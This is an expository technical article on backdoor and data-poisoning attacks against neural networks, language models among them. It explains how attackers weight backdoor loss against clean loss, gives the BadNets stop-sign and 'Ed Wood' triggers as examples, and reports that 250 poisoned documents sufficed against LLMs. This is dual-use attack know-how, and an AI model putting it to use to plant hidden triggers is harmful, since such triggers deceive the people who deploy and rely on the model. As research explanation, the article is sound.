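# Loss re-weighting in backdoor and data-poisoning attacks on neural networks

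## Backdoors, data poisoning and the training loss

A backdoor attack interferes with the training of a neural network so that the network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output chosen by the attacker whenever an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Most backdoor attacks use data poisoning, which means inserting or altering training examples. The network has to learn both its ordinary task and the attacker's hidden task in a single training process. Loss re-weighting changes how much each task counts in the training loss, the number that training is designed to reduce.

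The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was software that generated signatures for computer worms. It credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Researchers have since put backdoors into speech systems, malware detectors and language models as well as image classifiers.

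### How training works

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. It takes an input x, such as an image or a sentence, and produces an output F_θ(x). For a classifier, this output is usually a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts θ using examples, each of which pairs an input x with the output y that the network should produce.

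The loss of an example, L(F_θ(x), y), measures how far the network's output is from y. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label y. For a picture labeled "stop sign", the loss is about 0.11 if the network gives that label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gives it a probability of 0.01.

Training usually proceeds in batches of perhaps a few hundred examples. For each batch the training code averages the losses and computes the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the rate at which the average loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The update step then moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

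$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta L(F_\theta(x_i),\,y_i)$$

Here B is the number of examples in the batch, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Practical optimisers often rescale the step, but they still start from this gradient. Training repeats this update over many batches.

The formula multiplies each example's loss by the same factor, 1/B, even if an attacker has deliberately mislabelled the example. If 1% of the training examples come from the attacker and a batch holds 256, the attacker supplies about 2.6 terms of the sum on average. To gain more influence over the update, the attacker can supply more terms, change their contents, or change the factor in front of them.

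### Triggers, targets and how to score them

Gu and colleagues attacked a detector that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, onto training images of stop signs and relabelled those images as speed-limit signs. The square is the trigger and "speed limit" is the target output. After training, the network classified 90.3% of the test stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. This is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test inputs on which the model gives the attacker's target output. Clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary test inputs, was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained on unpoisoned data. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

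The small drop in clean accuracy is an average, and some classes changed more than others. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. When the trigger was a picture of a bomb, speed-limit accuracy fell to 76.3%, but the average was still 87.1%. A backdoor can therefore noticeably reduce accuracy on its target class with little effect on the average.

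For text, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, trained a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative to rate any review as positive if it mentioned "Ed Wood", a director with a reputation as the worst of all time. Accuracy on the ordinary task went from 91.4% to 91.3%, and accuracy on the backdoor task rose from 53% to 98%. With only two labels, a model without the backdoor gives the attacker's answer about half the time, so the attack accounts for 45 percentage points of the final 98%. In the same paper's experiments on ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 labels, backdoor accuracy started at 0%.

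The Ed Wood trigger works even when a reviewer with no connection to the attack happens to mention the name. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger is simply another feature of the data, and that without further assumptions no procedure can tell it apart from a naturally occurring one. They pasted computer-generated hats onto training pictures of cats without changing the labels, and adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the model towards "cat". They also point out that a tennis ball in an image already pulls ordinary ImageNet models towards "tennis ball", with no attacker involved.

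Models that generate text need different metrics. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) measure the share of triggered prompts that elicit the target behaviour, such as refusing a harmless request or replying with a fixed threatening sentence. They measure clean performance on prompts without the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to switch from English to German after a trigger. Their ASR is the share of triggered generations that switch, and their clean accuracy is the share of untriggered generations that do not. This clean accuracy does not detect whether a model that stays in English writes worse than before, so studies of generative models often need a separate quality score.

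The poisoning rate p is the share of poisoned examples in the training set. Gu and colleagues add triggered copies of some training images and keep the originals, so copying a tenth of the images gives a rate of 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%. Others replace the originals, which would make the rate 10%. Khaddaj and colleagues use α for the largest share that the attacker may alter, but other papers use α for loss coefficients.

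The rate can also be a poor guide to whether an attack will work, because success can depend on the number of poisoned documents instead. Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text, and mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but they saw no success with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens (word fragments) for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

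### Indiscriminate and targeted poisoning

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, separates three aims of poisoning, only one of which is to install a backdoor. It illustrates them with a street-sign classifier. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants the classifier to be wrong in general, so that it reads even ordinary stop signs as speed limits. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants it to misread one particular stop sign but read nearly all others correctly. A backdoor makes it misread every stop sign that carries the trigger, including signs the attacker has never seen.

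Indiscriminate poisoning, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers the accuracy that developers routinely monitor, so they can usually detect it. Cinà and colleagues add that it makes no sense for an attacker who trains the model on the victim's behalf, because the victim would test the model and reject it. An indiscriminate attacker's only objective is to destroy clean accuracy. A targeted attacker has to preserve clean accuracy, but the hidden task covers only a handful of inputs. A backdoor, like the ordinary task, has to generalise to new inputs, in its case ones that contain the trigger.

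NIST also describes backdoor attacks as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data, because someone has to add the trigger to the input. This is true of the yellow square example but not the Ed Wood example, where the trigger appears in inputs without the attacker adding it.

In NIST's taxonomy, "model poisoning" means that the attacker alters the model's parameters instead of its data. The term describes the method rather than the aim, so the result may be a targeted attack or a backdoor.

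### Four kinds of attacker

The clean loss is the training loss on ordinary inputs with their correct outputs, and the backdoor loss is the training loss on triggered inputs with the attacker's chosen outputs. The loss weight is how much the backdoor loss counts relative to the clean loss. Whether an attacker can set this weight depends on which part of training they control.

Some attackers control only part of the training data, which the victim collects from the web or from contractors before running the training. NIST notes that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. The victim's code averages the losses, so this attacker cannot set the loss weight and can influence the balance between clean and poisoned losses only through the number and content of the poisoned examples. In clean-label attacks, the attacker also cannot choose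 the labels and typically needs more poisoned examples.

An attacker at the other extreme controls the whole training run. Gu and colleagues imagine a user who sends a network design and a training set to an outside company and gets back trained parameters. The company may add data, change the learning rate or write the parameters by hand, so it can choose any loss weight. But the model must still pass the user's acceptance test on held-back examples, which the company does not see. Gu and colleagues used little of this freedom in their experiments. They poisoned the training set and, in some runs, changed the learning rate or batch size to get the training to converge. Someone who publishes a ready-made model for download is in much the same position as the company.

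Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov describe an attacker who controls only the code that computes the loss. Developers import such code from open-source libraries, and in the three popular repositories the two authors examined, the tests checked the shape of the loss but not its value. The attacker can write the loss weight directly into the code but sees neither the training data nor the resulting model, so they cannot try several weights and keep the best. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that no weight chosen in advance is safe, because the right one depends on the data and the model, and a bad one leaves the model unable to learn one of the two tasks. Their attack code therefore computes the weights during training.

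The remaining attacker is a participant in federated learning, where many parties train copies of a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates, typically by averaging. *HPE* (2026), an attack on federated models that learn from unlabelled data, assumes a participant who can plant triggers in local data, redesign the loss function and change the local training process at will, but who typically cannot reach the system's other critical components. *FedGraph* (2026), which proposes a defence for language models, adds that the participant can decide which updates to upload. This attacker can therefore set the loss weight when training their own copy, but affects the shared model only through their updates, which are diluted by everyone else's. *HPE* accordingly lists making the backdoor survive later rounds of training among the attacker's goals.

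### The attacker's two goals

Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, write the goals as two inequalities. Let F be a network trained honestly and F_b the backdoored one, let x be an ordinary input with correct label y, and let x* be a triggered input with target output y*. Then the attacker wants

$$P(F_b(x)=y)\;\ge\;P(F(x)=y)-\varepsilon_1$$

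$$P(F_b(x^*)=y^*)\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon_2$$

with ε₁ and ε₂ both small and ideally zero. The first line keeps clean accuracy within a margin ε₁ of the unattacked model, and the second keeps ASR within ε₂ of 1. On the published test figures, the yellow square needs ε₁ = 0.007 and ε₂ = 0.097, and the Ed Wood backdoor needs 0.001 and 0.02.

Khaddaj and colleagues call the same two goals imperceptibility and effectiveness, and *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a theoretical treatment of federated backdoors, presents them as a multi-objective optimisation problem. Gu and colleagues state the first goal differently. Their user accepts any model whose accuracy reaches a fixed threshold a*, because the user usually has no honestly trained model for comparison. This criterion can be much more lenient. If an honestly trained model would score 90% and the user requires 85%, the attacker's model can be five percentage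 points less accurate and still be accepted.

Training cannot pursue either inequality directly. Accuracy and ASR count right answers, and a tiny change to the parameters usually flips none of them, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. Training has to lower the clean loss and the backdoor loss instead, which are imperfect proxies. For example, a triggered stop sign counts as a success once "speed limit" is the most probable label, say at 0.6, but its cross-entropy loss keeps falling from 0.51 towards zero as that probability rises to 1. Lowering the backdoor loss further may then add nothing to the ASR, but the loss still affects the gradient. Since an update step can only descend a single number, the attacker has to combine the two losses, most often as a weighted sum.

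## What the weight in a combined loss means

Write L_c(θ) for the clean loss and L_b(θ) for the backdoor loss of a network with parameters θ. Papers combine the two in one of two standard forms:

$$J_\lambda(\theta) = L_c(\theta) + \lambda\,L_b(\theta)$$

$$J_\alpha(\theta) = (1-\alpha)\,L_c(\theta) + \alpha\,L_b(\theta)$$

In the λ form, the loss weight λ can be any number from zero upwards. Mahmoud and colleagues use this form for language models and describe λ as controlling the strength of the backdoor. In the α form, α runs from 0 to 1 and the two factors always add up to 1. The forms express the same balance when the backdoor factor divided by the clean factor is the same in both, that is, when λ = α/(1 − α). Solving for α gives

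$$\alpha = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Equal weighting means λ = 1 or α = 0.5, and λ = 9 corresponds to α = 0.9. Training on the backdoor loss alone requires α = 1, which the λ form only approaches as λ grows without limit.

The letter a paper uses for the weight does not reliably show which form its loss takes. *FlowHijack* (2026), an attack on models that control robots from images and instructions, writes α for the backdoor weight but defines it relative to the clean loss, so its α is a λ. Confusing the two would make little difference at its chosen value of 0.05, since λ = 0.05 converts to α = 0.048, but it would matter at 0.5, since α = 0.5 converts to λ = 1. *FlowHijack* also has a third loss with its own factor β, so there are two ratios to choose instead of one. *CUBA* (2025), an attack on image classifiers, balances the main task and the backdoor task with two coefficients, v and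 ς, but only their quotient affects the balance. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses γ for the poisoning rate, which is not a loss weight.

### Why only the ratio matters

Multiplying J_α by 1 + λ gives exactly J_λ. The two forms therefore differ only by a positive factor that does not depend on θ, and any parameters that minimise one also minimise the other. A training run can still come out differently, because the update step depends on the length of the gradient as well as its direction. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate η, multiplying the whole loss by a constant c gives

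$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla(cJ) = \theta - (c\eta)\,\nabla J$$

which is the update for the original loss with learning rate cη. Training on J_λ with learning rate η is thus the same as training on J_α with learning rate (1 + λ)η.

This complicates comparisons between values of λ. An experimenter who raises λ from 1 to 9 and leaves the learning rate alone changes the balance from 1:1 to 1:9, but also raises the total weight from 2 to 10, so some of the difference in results may come from longer steps. The α form avoids this because its total weight is always 1. (If the loss also contains a penalty on large parameters, that penalty is a third term, and scaling only the other two changes their balance against it.)

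Many networks train with Adam, an optimiser that sets the step length separately for each parameter. It keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* (2019) gives the update as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for the first few steps, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying the whole loss by c multiplies m̂ by c and v̂ by c². The square root turns c² back into c, so the factor cancels except for the effect of ε. *Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on training with low-precision arithmetic, gives the corresponding result under the assumptions that ε is zero and the scaling factor stays constant over all steps. Real training uses a small positive ε, so scaling the loss has almost no effect unless it makes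 the gradients comparable to ε.

Adam cancels a factor applied to both losses, but not λ, which multiplies only the backdoor loss. Suppose that for one parameter the clean loss has gradient 1 and the backdoor loss has gradient −0.2. With λ = 1, the combined gradient is 0.8, and Adam lowers the parameter. Doubling both losses doubles the combined gradient to 1.6, but Adam takes the same step. With λ = 10, the combined gradient is 1 − 2 = −1, and Adam raises the parameter instead.

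Adam does remove the weight in one case, where parameters receive gradient from only one loss. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich, Kirchdorfer et al., 2023) examines networks with a shared body and a separate output layer, or head, for each task. Under Adam, a constant factor on one task's loss cancels in that task's head but not in the shared body. Under plain gradient descent, it cancels in neither. A backdoored classifier normally sends clean and triggered inputs through all the same layers, so λ should keep most of its effect. But by the same algebra, parameters that receive almost all their gradient from triggered inputs, such as those feeding a unit that only the trigger activates, would move at nearly the same speed whatever the value of λ.

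Elich and colleagues point out that the cancellation is incomplete when the factor changes during training, because Adam's running averages still contain gradients computed under the old factor. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* warns against giving each task its own Adam optimiser and then scaling the tasks' gradients, since each optimiser cancels the scaling. With separate optimisers, the weights have to be applied to the learning rates instead.

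An experiment outside security shows the effect of the ratio between weights. In *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting network on three sources of sine waves that differed only in scale. Computing a squared-error loss in the original units gave the sources weights of roughly 1, 10 and 100. Under stochastic gradient descent, the source with the largest weight converged 50 times faster than the source with the smallest. Matching the overall size of the gradient did not remove this disparity, but computing the loss on rescaled values made the weights equal and removed it.

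### Two ways of averaging, and the effective share

We have not yet said what the backdoor loss L_b is averaged over. Papers follow two conventions, and the same weight means very different things in each.

With separate averages, L_c is the mean loss over the clean examples and L_b is the mean loss over the poisoned ones. The sizes of the two sets then drop out. With a single average, the training code multiplies the loss of each poisoned example by a per-example weight w, adds up all the losses and divides by the total number of examples N. If a share p of the examples is poisoned, this comes to

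$$J_w = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\text{clean}} L_i + w\sum_{\text{poisoned}} L_i\Big) = (1-p)\,L_c + wp\,L_b$$

where L_c and L_b on the right are again the separate averages. Dividing by 1 − p puts this into the λ form, with λ = wp/(1 − p).

The effective share is the fraction of the total weight that falls on poisoned examples. In the single average, the clean examples carry a weight of (1 − p)N between them and the poisoned ones carry wpN, so

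$$\text{effective share} = \frac{wp}{1-p+wp}$$

The effective share equals λ/(1 + λ), which is the α of the α form, provided that each loss is averaged separately.

Take 10,000 training examples, 100 of them poisoned, so that p = 1%.

| Weight w on each poisoned example | Total clean weight | Total poisoned weight | Effective share | Equivalent λ (separate averages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,900 | 100 | 1% | 0.0101 |
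| 10 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 9.2% | 0.101 |
| 99 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% | 1 |
| 990 | 9,900 | 99,000 | 90.9% | 10 |

With w = 1, the poisoned data's effective share of the loss equals the poisoning rate, here 1%. Raising w to 10 gives slightly less than ten times that share, because the total weight grows too. At w = 99, the poisoned examples count as much as all the clean ones together, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1 when the poisoned and clean losses are averaged separately. A reported weight of 1 can therefore mean an effective share of 1% if it refers to w, or 50% if it refers to λ.

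Published formulas often don't make clear whether λ weights averages or individual examples. Pang and colleagues write the attack loss as the unweighted sum of a clean average and a backdoor average, which is λ = 1 whatever their γ. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) write the same sum in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, and they poison 10% of the training set in their experiments. Taken literally, their formula puts half the weight on the poisoned examples, while ordinary training on the mixed set would put 10% there, which is λ = 0.11. Such an equation may express only the attacker's aim, not the sum that the training code computes. Mahmoud and colleagues put both losses inside one expectation over the combined dataset, so their λ could be a weight between averages or a weight per example.

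Summing the losses instead of averaging them doesn't change what the weight means. *CUBA*, for instance, defines ordinary training as minimising the sum of the losses over all N examples. This sum is N times the average, so a factor on each poisoned term is again w, and the extra factor of N affects only the step length.

When the clean and backdoor losses are averaged separately, a batch needs at least one poisoned example to have a backdoor average. With randomly drawn batches of 256 and p = 1%, about 8% of batches contain none, so the backdoor loss contributes nothing to those updates. Drawing clean and poisoned examples separately avoids this problem.

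The influence of poisoned examples on an update depends on the size of their losses and gradients as well as their effective share of the weight. Early in training, a network might have a loss of 0.11 on clean examples it already classifies well and 4.6 on poisoned examples whose assigned labels it does not yet predict. With an effective share of 1%, the poisoned examples would then supply about 30% of the total loss. Their contribution shrinks as the network learns them, even though their weight stays the same.

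### Repeating an example and up-weighting it

Multiplying a poisoned example's loss by ten has the same effect on the sum of gradients over the full dataset as adding nine copies of the example to the training set. In both cases, the example contributes ten times its original gradient. If the gradients are averaged, the results differ only in overall scale, because the set with copies has more examples to divide by.

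The general principle is importance weighting. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, start from an identity that lets an average over one distribution π stand in for a weighted average over another distribution q:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\,g(x)\right]$$

Let q be the actual training set, with a poisoned share p, and π an imaginary one with a poisoned share s. The identity gives each poisoned example the weight s/p and each clean example the weight (1 − s)/(1 − p). For p = 1% and s = 50%, these weights are 50 and 0.505, a ratio of 99, as in the table. Training with the weighted loss is therefore equivalent, on average, to training on a dataset that actually contains the effective share s of poisoned examples.

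"On average" matters because stochastic gradient descent updates the parameters from small random samples. *Why Resampling Outperforms Reweighting for Correcting Sampling Bias with Stochastic Gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares two corrections for datasets in which one group is too rare. Resampling draws the rare group more often, and reweighting multiplies its loss. Both have the same expected gradient, but their gradients vary around it by different amounts.

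Suppose that each step uses a single example, and that all clean examples have gradient g_c and all poisoned ones g_b. In the notation above, the mean squared length of the gradient is

$$\text{resampling:}\quad (1-s)\,\|g_c\|^2 + s\,\|g_b\|^2$$

$$\text{reweighting:}\quad \frac{(1-s)^2}{1-p}\,\|g_c\|^2 + \frac{s^2}{p}\,\|g_b\|^2$$

The variance is the expected squared length of the gradient minus the squared length of the expected gradient. Both methods have the same expected gradient, so only the first term differs. With p = 1% and s = 50%, the factor on ‖g_b‖² in that term is 0.5 for resampling and 25 for reweighting. Resampling takes a step of ordinary length towards the backdoor about half the time, while reweighting takes one 50 times as long once in a hundred steps. Larger batches reduce both variances but leave their ratio unchanged.

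An and colleagues show the consequences with a single parameter θ. Their loss has a shallower minimum at −1, from group 1, and a deeper one at 1, from group 2. Group 2 should have 60% of the weight but supplies only 10% of the data, so reweighting multiplies its gradient by 6. With a learning rate of 0.5, each draw from group 2 near θ = 1 moves the parameter by three times its distance from the minimum, so it lands on the other side, twice as far away. Starting from 1.1, successive draws from group 2 take it to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2, and draws from group 1 then move it towards the wrong minimum at −1. Under resampling, a run that started at 2.0 still settled near 1.

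Their stability conditions require that the expected squared distance from the minimum at 1 not grow from step to step. For resampling, this simplifies to a learning rate η ≤ 2, and for reweighting to η ≤ 2f/a, where f is the group's share of the data and a its intended share of the weight. In the example, the reweighting limit is 0.33, which explains why a learning rate of 0.5 fails. With f = 1% and a = 50%, the limit would fall to 0.04. These values are specific to this toy loss and to one-example steps, but the fiftyfold difference between the limits of 2 and 0.04 comes directly from the weights.

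A small learning rate does not always help. An and colleagues ran both methods on a different pair of losses, which were piecewise linear, at η = 0.12 from a point near the better minimum. The reweighted run eventually jumped to the worse minimum, while the resampled run stayed. Noise is stronger on the side where the up-weighted group dominates, so the parameter tends to leave that side.

The difference also appears in real networks trained with Adam. An and colleagues predicted which bank customers would open a term deposit, using data on 4,640 who did and 36,548 who did not. They scored the models by ROC-AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Averaged over ten runs, resampling scored 0.9516, reweighting 0.9312 and no correction 0.9277. These networks trained for only five passes through the data, so slower learning could account for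 part of the gap. When the task was predicting house prices and training ran for 400 passes, the mean squared error with resampling was still at least 11% lower than with any version of reweighting.

Later work gives a milder picture. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Upsample or Upweight?* that resampling and reweighting have equal losses over the full dataset and that reweighting never has the lower gradient variance. They also trained translation models on a large language pair together with English–Romanian, which had only 600,000 examples. In the run paired with Czech, the variance of the gradient's length between batches was 2.25 with reweighting and 0.62 with resampling. Resampling learned faster, but both methods reached the same validation loss after enough training. Heavy resampling also made the model overfit Romanian before it had finished learning the larger language. *Exploring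 Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021), a theoretical study of rare classes, likewise concludes that repeating data can give much less variable updates than weighting it.

None of these experiments involved a backdoor. If their results carry over to backdoors, putting a large w on a few poisoned examples is a noisier way to reach a given effective share than repeating them often, most noticeably in short runs or with high learning rates. An attacker who controls only the data can repeat examples but cannot set w.

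### What counts as re-weighting

Strictly speaking, re-weighting multiplies the backdoor loss by a constant relative to the clean loss and leaves both loss functions otherwise unchanged. This definition excludes several other changes that can raise the attack success rate in a similar way.

A stronger trigger, such as a larger yellow square on a stop sign, changes the inputs inside L_b, and the new L_b is generally not a constant multiple of the old one as a function of θ. The larger square may well be easier to learn, and the ASR may rise as it would with a larger λ, but λ and the effective share stay the same.

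Conversely, a change can re-weight the loss without an explicit weight in the code. In Stepka and colleagues' forecasting models, converting predictions back to their original units before computing the loss multiplies each series' loss by its scale for absolute error, or by its scale squared for squared error. This factor is the same for every θ, so it acts as a weight. Such weights are easy to overlook. Only 9 of the 24 forecasting models in their survey came with a paper that explicitly documented whether the loss used original or rescaled values.

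A higher learning rate multiplies the steps for both losses by the same amount, so it is not a re-weighting. Gu and colleagues therefore did not change the balance between the losses when they adjusted the learning rate to make their poisoned training converge. Using a separate learning rate for each loss can re-weight them. *Adaptive Scheduling for Multi-Task Learning* points out that scaling one task's learning rate is equivalent to scaling its gradient under standard stochastic gradient descent, though not under Adam. An attacker who used standard stochastic gradient descent and multiplied the learning rate by ten for the backdoor loss alone would therefore be using λ = 10.

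The effect of enlarging the poisoned set depends on the averaging convention. In a single average with w = 1, adding 900 poisoned examples to the 9,900 clean and 100 poisoned ones raises the effective share from 1% to 9.2%, as w = 10 did. With separate averages, the same addition leaves λ and the effective share unchanged. If the 900 additions are copies, adding them to a single average is equivalent to re-weighting, apart from the difference in noise. If they are new images with the trigger on other signs and backgrounds, L_b also changes, and the network gets more varied evidence of what the trigger is. The effective share is the same for copies and new examples. It also doesn't predict success by itself, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share.

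## When the clean and backdoor objectives compete

A larger λ makes training favour the backdoor loss over the clean loss. Whether raising attack success this way also lowers clean accuracy depends mainly on whether the parameters that produce the backdoor also affect the output on ordinary inputs. Two models small enough to solve by hand show both cases.

### One shared parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ. The clean task needs θ = 0 and the backdoor needs θ = 1, with squared-error losses:

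$$L_c = \tfrac12\theta^2, \qquad L_b = \tfrac12(\theta-1)^2$$

The derivative of L_c + λL_b is θ + λ(θ − 1), which is zero at θ = λ/(1 + λ). This value equals the backdoor's effective share, so a backdoor with 10% of the total weight moves the optimal parameter 10% of the way from 0 to 1.

| λ | Best θ | Clean loss | Backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.0041 | 0.4132 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1250 | 0.1250 |
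| 10 | 0.909 | 0.4132 | 0.0041 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 10 divides the backdoor loss by 100 but multiplies the clean loss by 100, and no value of λ makes both small.

Even here, competition between the objectives raises the losses but doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy. Suppose ordinary inputs keep their correct label as long as θ is below 0.6, and triggered inputs get the attacker's label once θ is above 0.4. Then any λ between 0.67 and 1.5 gives perfect clean accuracy and a perfect ASR, although neither loss is zero.

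### A parameter that only the trigger uses

Now add a second parameter φ that acts only when the trigger is present. The clean loss stays the same, and the backdoor loss becomes

$$L_b = \tfrac12(\theta+\phi-1)^2$$

At θ = 0 and φ = 1, both losses are zero. This is the only minimum of L_c + λL_b for every positive λ, though the weight still affects how training reaches this point.

In the traffic-sign example, φ could be the strength of a connection from a unit that responds only to the yellow square. A linear model, whose output is a weighted sum w·x of the input's components, has such a parameter whenever ordinary inputs have no component along some direction u, because changing w along u then leaves the outputs on those inputs unchanged. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) analyses an attack that uses a single poisoned example, a multiple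 of a chosen direction u. It also bounds the poisoned model's error on clean data and finds that the attack has limited impact on the ordinary task.

The trade-off returns if φ cannot produce the backdoor alone. If the model lacks the capacity to raise φ above 0.5, the other 0.5 must come from θ, and the best θ is half of λ/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, each loss is 0.031, a quarter of its value in the shared model.

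A penalty on φ has a similar effect. The objective becomes

$$J = \tfrac12\theta^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}(\theta+\phi-1)^2 + \tfrac{\mu}{2}\phi^2$$

where μ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$\theta = \frac{\lambda\mu}{\lambda+\mu+\lambda\mu}, \qquad \phi = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu+\lambda\mu}$$

| λ | Clean loss, μ = 0.1 | Backdoor loss, μ = 0.1 | Clean loss, μ = 1 | Backdoor loss, μ = 1 |
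|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0011 | 0.1134 | 0.0035 | 0.3472 |
| 1 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0556 | 0.0556 |
| 10 | 0.0041 | 0.00004 | 0.1134 | 0.0011 |

With the weak penalty, the attacker can raise λ from 1 to 10 and cut the backdoor loss by a factor of about 85, while increasing the clean loss by only 17%. θ never exceeds μ/(1 + μ), here 0.091, however large λ becomes, so the clean loss never exceeds 0.0041. As μ grows, φ shrinks towards zero and the results approach those of the shared model.

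The penalty adds μ/2 to the loss at θ = 0, φ = 1, so training converges to a different point, even though this one is still attainable. Weight decay, the common penalty on large parameters, works this way, as does a term that keeps a fine-tuned model close to the original.

The loss weight λ matters when triggered and ordinary inputs depend on the same features, when the network is short of capacity, or when training penalises the change that the backdoor needs. If none of these conditions holds, λ can vary over a wide range without changing the optimum.

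### Conflicting gradients

Two losses have conflicting gradients when the inner product of those gradients is negative, so that a small step down one gradient raises the other loss. In the one-parameter model, the gradients are θ and θ − 1, which have opposite signs everywhere between 0 and 1, so any small step there lowers one loss and raises the other. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (Lin, Zhen and colleagues, 2019) calls such a point Pareto critical, meaning that no small change improves all the losses at once.

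A conflict between gradients does not by itself make a point Pareto critical. In the two-parameter model without a penalty, the gradients with respect to (θ, φ) are

$$\nabla L_c = (\theta,\,0), \qquad \nabla L_b = -(1-\theta-\phi)\,(1,\,1)$$

The inner product of the two losses' gradients is −θ(1 − θ − φ), which is negative whenever θ is positive and θ + φ is below 1. The angle between the gradients is then 135 degrees rather than 180, so some steps still lower both losses, such as lowering θ by a small amount and raising φ by twice as much.

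Suppose training starts at θ = φ = 0 with λ = 1 and takes very small steps. The backdoor gradient raises both parameters equally at first, because increasing either one reduces the backdoor loss. θ climbs to about 0.27 before the clean gradient outweighs the backdoor gradient and brings it back towards zero, while φ continues to 1. The gradients conflict at every point on this path after the start, yet both losses end at zero. With λ = 10, θ climbs to about 0.45. Someone who measured clean loss only in the middle of training would find it above zero by an amount that depends on λ, and would wrongly conclude that the two objectives are incompatible.

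*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* notes that earlier work identified orthogonality between the clean and backdoor gradients as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. When the gradients are orthogonal, a small gradient step on one loss leaves the other almost unchanged. In the two-parameter model, the φ part of the backdoor gradient is orthogonal to the clean gradient, and the θ part causes the conflict.

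### The Pareto front and what a weighted sum can reach

One model dominates another if it is no worse on either loss and better on at least one. A model is Pareto-optimal if no attainable model dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of loss pairs that the Pareto-optimal models achieve.

For the one-parameter model, the front is the curve

$$\sqrt{2L_c} + \sqrt{2L_b} = 1$$

which runs from (0, 0.5), where the clean loss is zero, to (0.5, 0), where the backdoor loss is zero. For the two-parameter model without a penalty, the front is the single point (0, 0). More attack success must cost clean performance only for a model that is already on a front with more than one point. A model that is not on the front can improve on both counts, for example through longer training or a better choice of trigger.

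Minimising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives a Pareto-optimal model, because a model that dominated it would have a smaller sum. The converse can fail. Suppose that only three models are attainable, with these pairs of clean and backdoor error:

| Model | Clean error | Backdoor error | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | λ |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.6λ |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 |

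None of the three dominates another, so all are Pareto-optimal. B has a smaller sum than A only when λ is above 1.5, and a smaller sum than C only when λ is below 0.67. No λ satisfies both conditions, so an attacker who tries every weight gets A when λ is below 1 and C when it is above 1, but never B. If B's errors were both 0.4 instead, B would have the smallest sum for every λ between 0.67 and 1.5.

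On a graph of clean error against backdoor error, pairs with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on λ. Minimising the sum moves this line towards the origin until it last touches an attainable point. That point cannot be B, because B and the origin are on opposite sides of the straight line from A to C. Lin and colleagues point out that, in general, weighted sums reach only the convex part of a front. In their synthetic example, 100 runs with random weights could not cover a concave front.

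An attacker could find B by setting a limit on the clean error instead of a weight. Among models whose clean error is at most 0.7, B has the lowest backdoor error. A limit is also closer to the attacker's goal as Fu and colleagues wrote it, which allows clean accuracy to fall by no more than a fixed margin. Other methods adjust the weights during training.

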